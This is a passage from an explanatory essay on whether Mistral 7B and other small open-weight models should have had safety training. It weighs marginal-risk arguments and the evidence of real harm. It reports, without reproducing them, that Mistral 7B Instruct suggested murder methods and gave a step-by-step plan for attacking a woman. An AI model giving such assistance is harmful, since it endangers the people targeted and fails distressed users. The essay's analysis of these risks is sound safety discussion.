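Open-source advocates often reply that a model only repeats what anyone can find online, and 404 Media accepted the point. This is especially plausible for a small model, which contains far fewer facts than a search engine can find. Somebody had almost certainly already published any facts Mistral 7B contained about making a weapon.

But a search engine presents the information differently. In 404 Media's example, Google put a domestic violence helpline first, while Mistral's model suggested methods of murder. A determined person could have scrolled past the helpline, but it matters more to someone who types the question in a moment of rage or despair and might still be talked out of it. The fair comparison for that person is with what a search would have shown them, and Mistral 7B Instruct was clearly worse.

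A chat model also does work that a search engine leaves to the user. Mistral's model gave its advice on attacking a woman in the street as a single list of steps. A search would have returned a page of links, probably including news reports and advice for victims, and the user would have had to assemble a plan from them. The user can also ask a chat model follow-up questions about their own situation.

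Google, unlike Mistral, was running a finished service, but that affects only who should add the protection. Until someone adds it, users of Mistral's model are worse off than Google's.

The reply fails when the harmful text does not exist yet. A small model can write a threatening message to a particular colleague or a racist pamphlet about a dispute in one town, and neither would already be on the internet.

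### Little added risk compared with what?

Estimates of a model's marginal risk depend on which other models people can already get. By September 2023, someone determined to get harmful text could already download base models and uncensored chat models, so Mistral 7B Instruct added little for them.

Mistral 7B did add something, because it was better than most of these models. According to Mistral AI, by 6 October people comparing answers on a website without knowing which model wrote them had preferred Mistral 7B's 5,020 times and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's 4,143 times. Mistral 7B also reached people who were not looking for an uncensored model, since the company had not labelled it as one at launch.

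A developer can test marginal risk instead of inferring it from size. OpenAI did so by retraining gpt-oss for harmful purposes before release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that OpenAI concluded the model did not pose a "substantially" greater danger. OpenAI still gave gpt-oss safety training.

The weakest step in the size defence, as OpenAI's decision suggests, is the inference that a model with low marginal risk needs no safety training. Low marginal risk is a good reason to release a model, but to decide whether to omit safety training, a developer has to compare the model with a safety-trained version and ask whether the harm that training would prevent outweighs its drawbacks.

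Mistral would have needed only a few hundred examples and some testing for safety training, with a risk of more false refusals. A small benefit would have justified that. Even if the model was useless to terrorists and most of its users were harmless hobbyists, training it to respond better to the occasional suicidal user would have been worthwhile.

A model's small size doesn't strengthen the case for leaving out safety training. The respectable reasons for leaving it out, such as letting application developers set their own limits, apply equally to a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 700 billion. Small size can justify a lighter programme of tests for weapons and cyberattacks, which is what Meta used it to justify.

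### Whether anyone has been harmed

It is unclear whether anyone has used Mistral 7B to hurt themselves or others. Röttger, 404 Media and later researchers recorded what the model wrote in tests but did not study what people did with its answers.

Such cases would be hard to find. Mistral receives no record of what people ask the copies they run themselves, so a case would probably come to light only if an investigator examined someone's computer or a user came forward. Puri points out that even when investigators know an attacker used AI, reports rarely name the model.

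One exception shows that a small model can cause serious harm. DeepNude, an app that turned ordinary photographs of women into fake nudes, used a variant of pix2pix, a lightweight image model. Puri reports that clones of the app still exist and contribute to sexual extortion. Investigators could identify the model because the app was public, but they would have no public app to examine if someone used Mistral 7B in private.

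Broader crime statistics do not settle the question either. Puri cites FBI figures that put losses from business email scams at $2.9 billion in 2023, with generative AI as a key driver, and a security company's finding that phishing rose by 1,265 per cent between October 2022 and September 2023. Mistral 7B came out in the last week of September 2023, so it cannot explain the rise in phishing and could have contributed to the email losses only in the last three months of the year.
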